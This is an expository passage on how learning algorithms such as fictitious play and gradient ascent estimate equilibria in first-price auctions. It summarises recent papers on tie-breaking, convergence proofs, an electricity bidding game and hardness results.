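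Symmetry saves a lot of computation. Bidders who share a bidding rule need only one update per round, however many there are. If their values are independent, the chance of winning can also be computed from a single distribution of bids. The formula for symmetric bidders provides an independent check on the result. However, a simulation with one shared rule can find only symmetric equilibria.

Heymann and Mertikopoulos (2026) applied fictitious play to auctions with correlated values in *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria*. In one test, a coin toss decides whether two bidders' values are both uniform between 0 and 2/3 or both uniform between 1/3 and 1. Fictitious play reached an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.000012. It also ended with a small ε in 20 randomly generated auctions with discrete, correlated values.

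Whether fictitious play came close to equilibrium depended on how the simulation handled ties. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction each value the object at 0 or 1 with equal probability. In equilibrium, a bidder with value 1 randomises over bids from 0 to 1/2, bidding at most b with probability 1/(1 − b) − 1. Every bid in that range gives her an expected payoff of 1/2. In Heymann and Mertikopoulos's simulations, fictitious play came close to this equilibrium only when nobody received the object after a tie. Splitting the object, or giving one to each highest bidder, did not work. They concede that their tie-breaking rule would be hard to justify in a real auction, but argue that it often changes the equilibrium very little. They do not claim that fictitious play converges in every first-price auction.

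Gradient methods make smaller adjustments, moving probability towards bids that currently earn more. The standard theory guarantees that they have no regret, meaning that over many rounds a type could not have earned noticeably more per round by always making the same bid. This guarantee is weak because many patterns of play far from equilibrium also satisfy it. When F is not concave, as with F(v) = v², the set of such patterns can remain large no matter how fine the grid of bids is.

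Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, offer a partial explanation of why gradient methods do better in practice. They study symmetric bidders with independent values and consider switches to a single bid, along with all gradient adjustments of a certain simple type. Patterns of play that none of these changes would improve form a smaller set, whose size they can measure with a linear program. In many cases the set shrinks towards the unique equilibrium as the grid becomes finer, including for some non-concave distributions. There is still no full proof of convergence.

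Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, have a proof for bidders whose values are fixed whole numbers. If the two bidders with the highest values use gradient ascent and nobody bids more than their value, average revenue eventually comes within 2 of the second-highest value or exceeds it. If the highest value is more than 2 above the second-highest, revenue converges to the second-highest value. With values of 100 and 60, for example, the seller would eventually earn 60 on average, as in a second-price auction. Earlier proofs for gradient ascent needed at least three bidders to share the highest value.

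In other games, learning can cycle or become chaotic. Convergence is easier to prove when a higher bid by one player always makes bidding higher more attractive to its rivals. Heymann and Jofré (2023), in *Some Bidding Games Converging to Their Unique Pure Equilibrium*, prove convergence for a market in which two electricity producers bid to supply two places joined by a power line. If both producers start by bidding their costs and each keeps adjusting its bid in the direction that raises its profit, the bids climb to the lowest equilibrium.

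If demand in each place is d and sending h units through the line loses rh² of them, two producers with the same known cost c each bid c/(1 − 2rd). With rd = 0.1 and c = 8, they bid 10. As the losses shrink to zero, the market becomes a first-price auction and the bids fall to cost. In that auction, payoffs jump at ties and a producer may give up when a rival undercuts her, so the proof no longer applies.

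The hardness results also apply to learning methods: any method that always found approximate equilibria quickly with correlated values could quickly solve every problem in PPAD. Ahunbay and colleagues read such results as evidence that gradient methods should converge slowly, if at all, in those settings. The 20 successful runs of fictitious play do not contradict this, because the hard auctions encode circuits and a randomly generated auction is unlikely to resemble them. A user can still check each run by computing the most that any type could gain by changing its bid. If that gain is small, the result is an approximate equilibrium of that auction, though the same method may fail on another.
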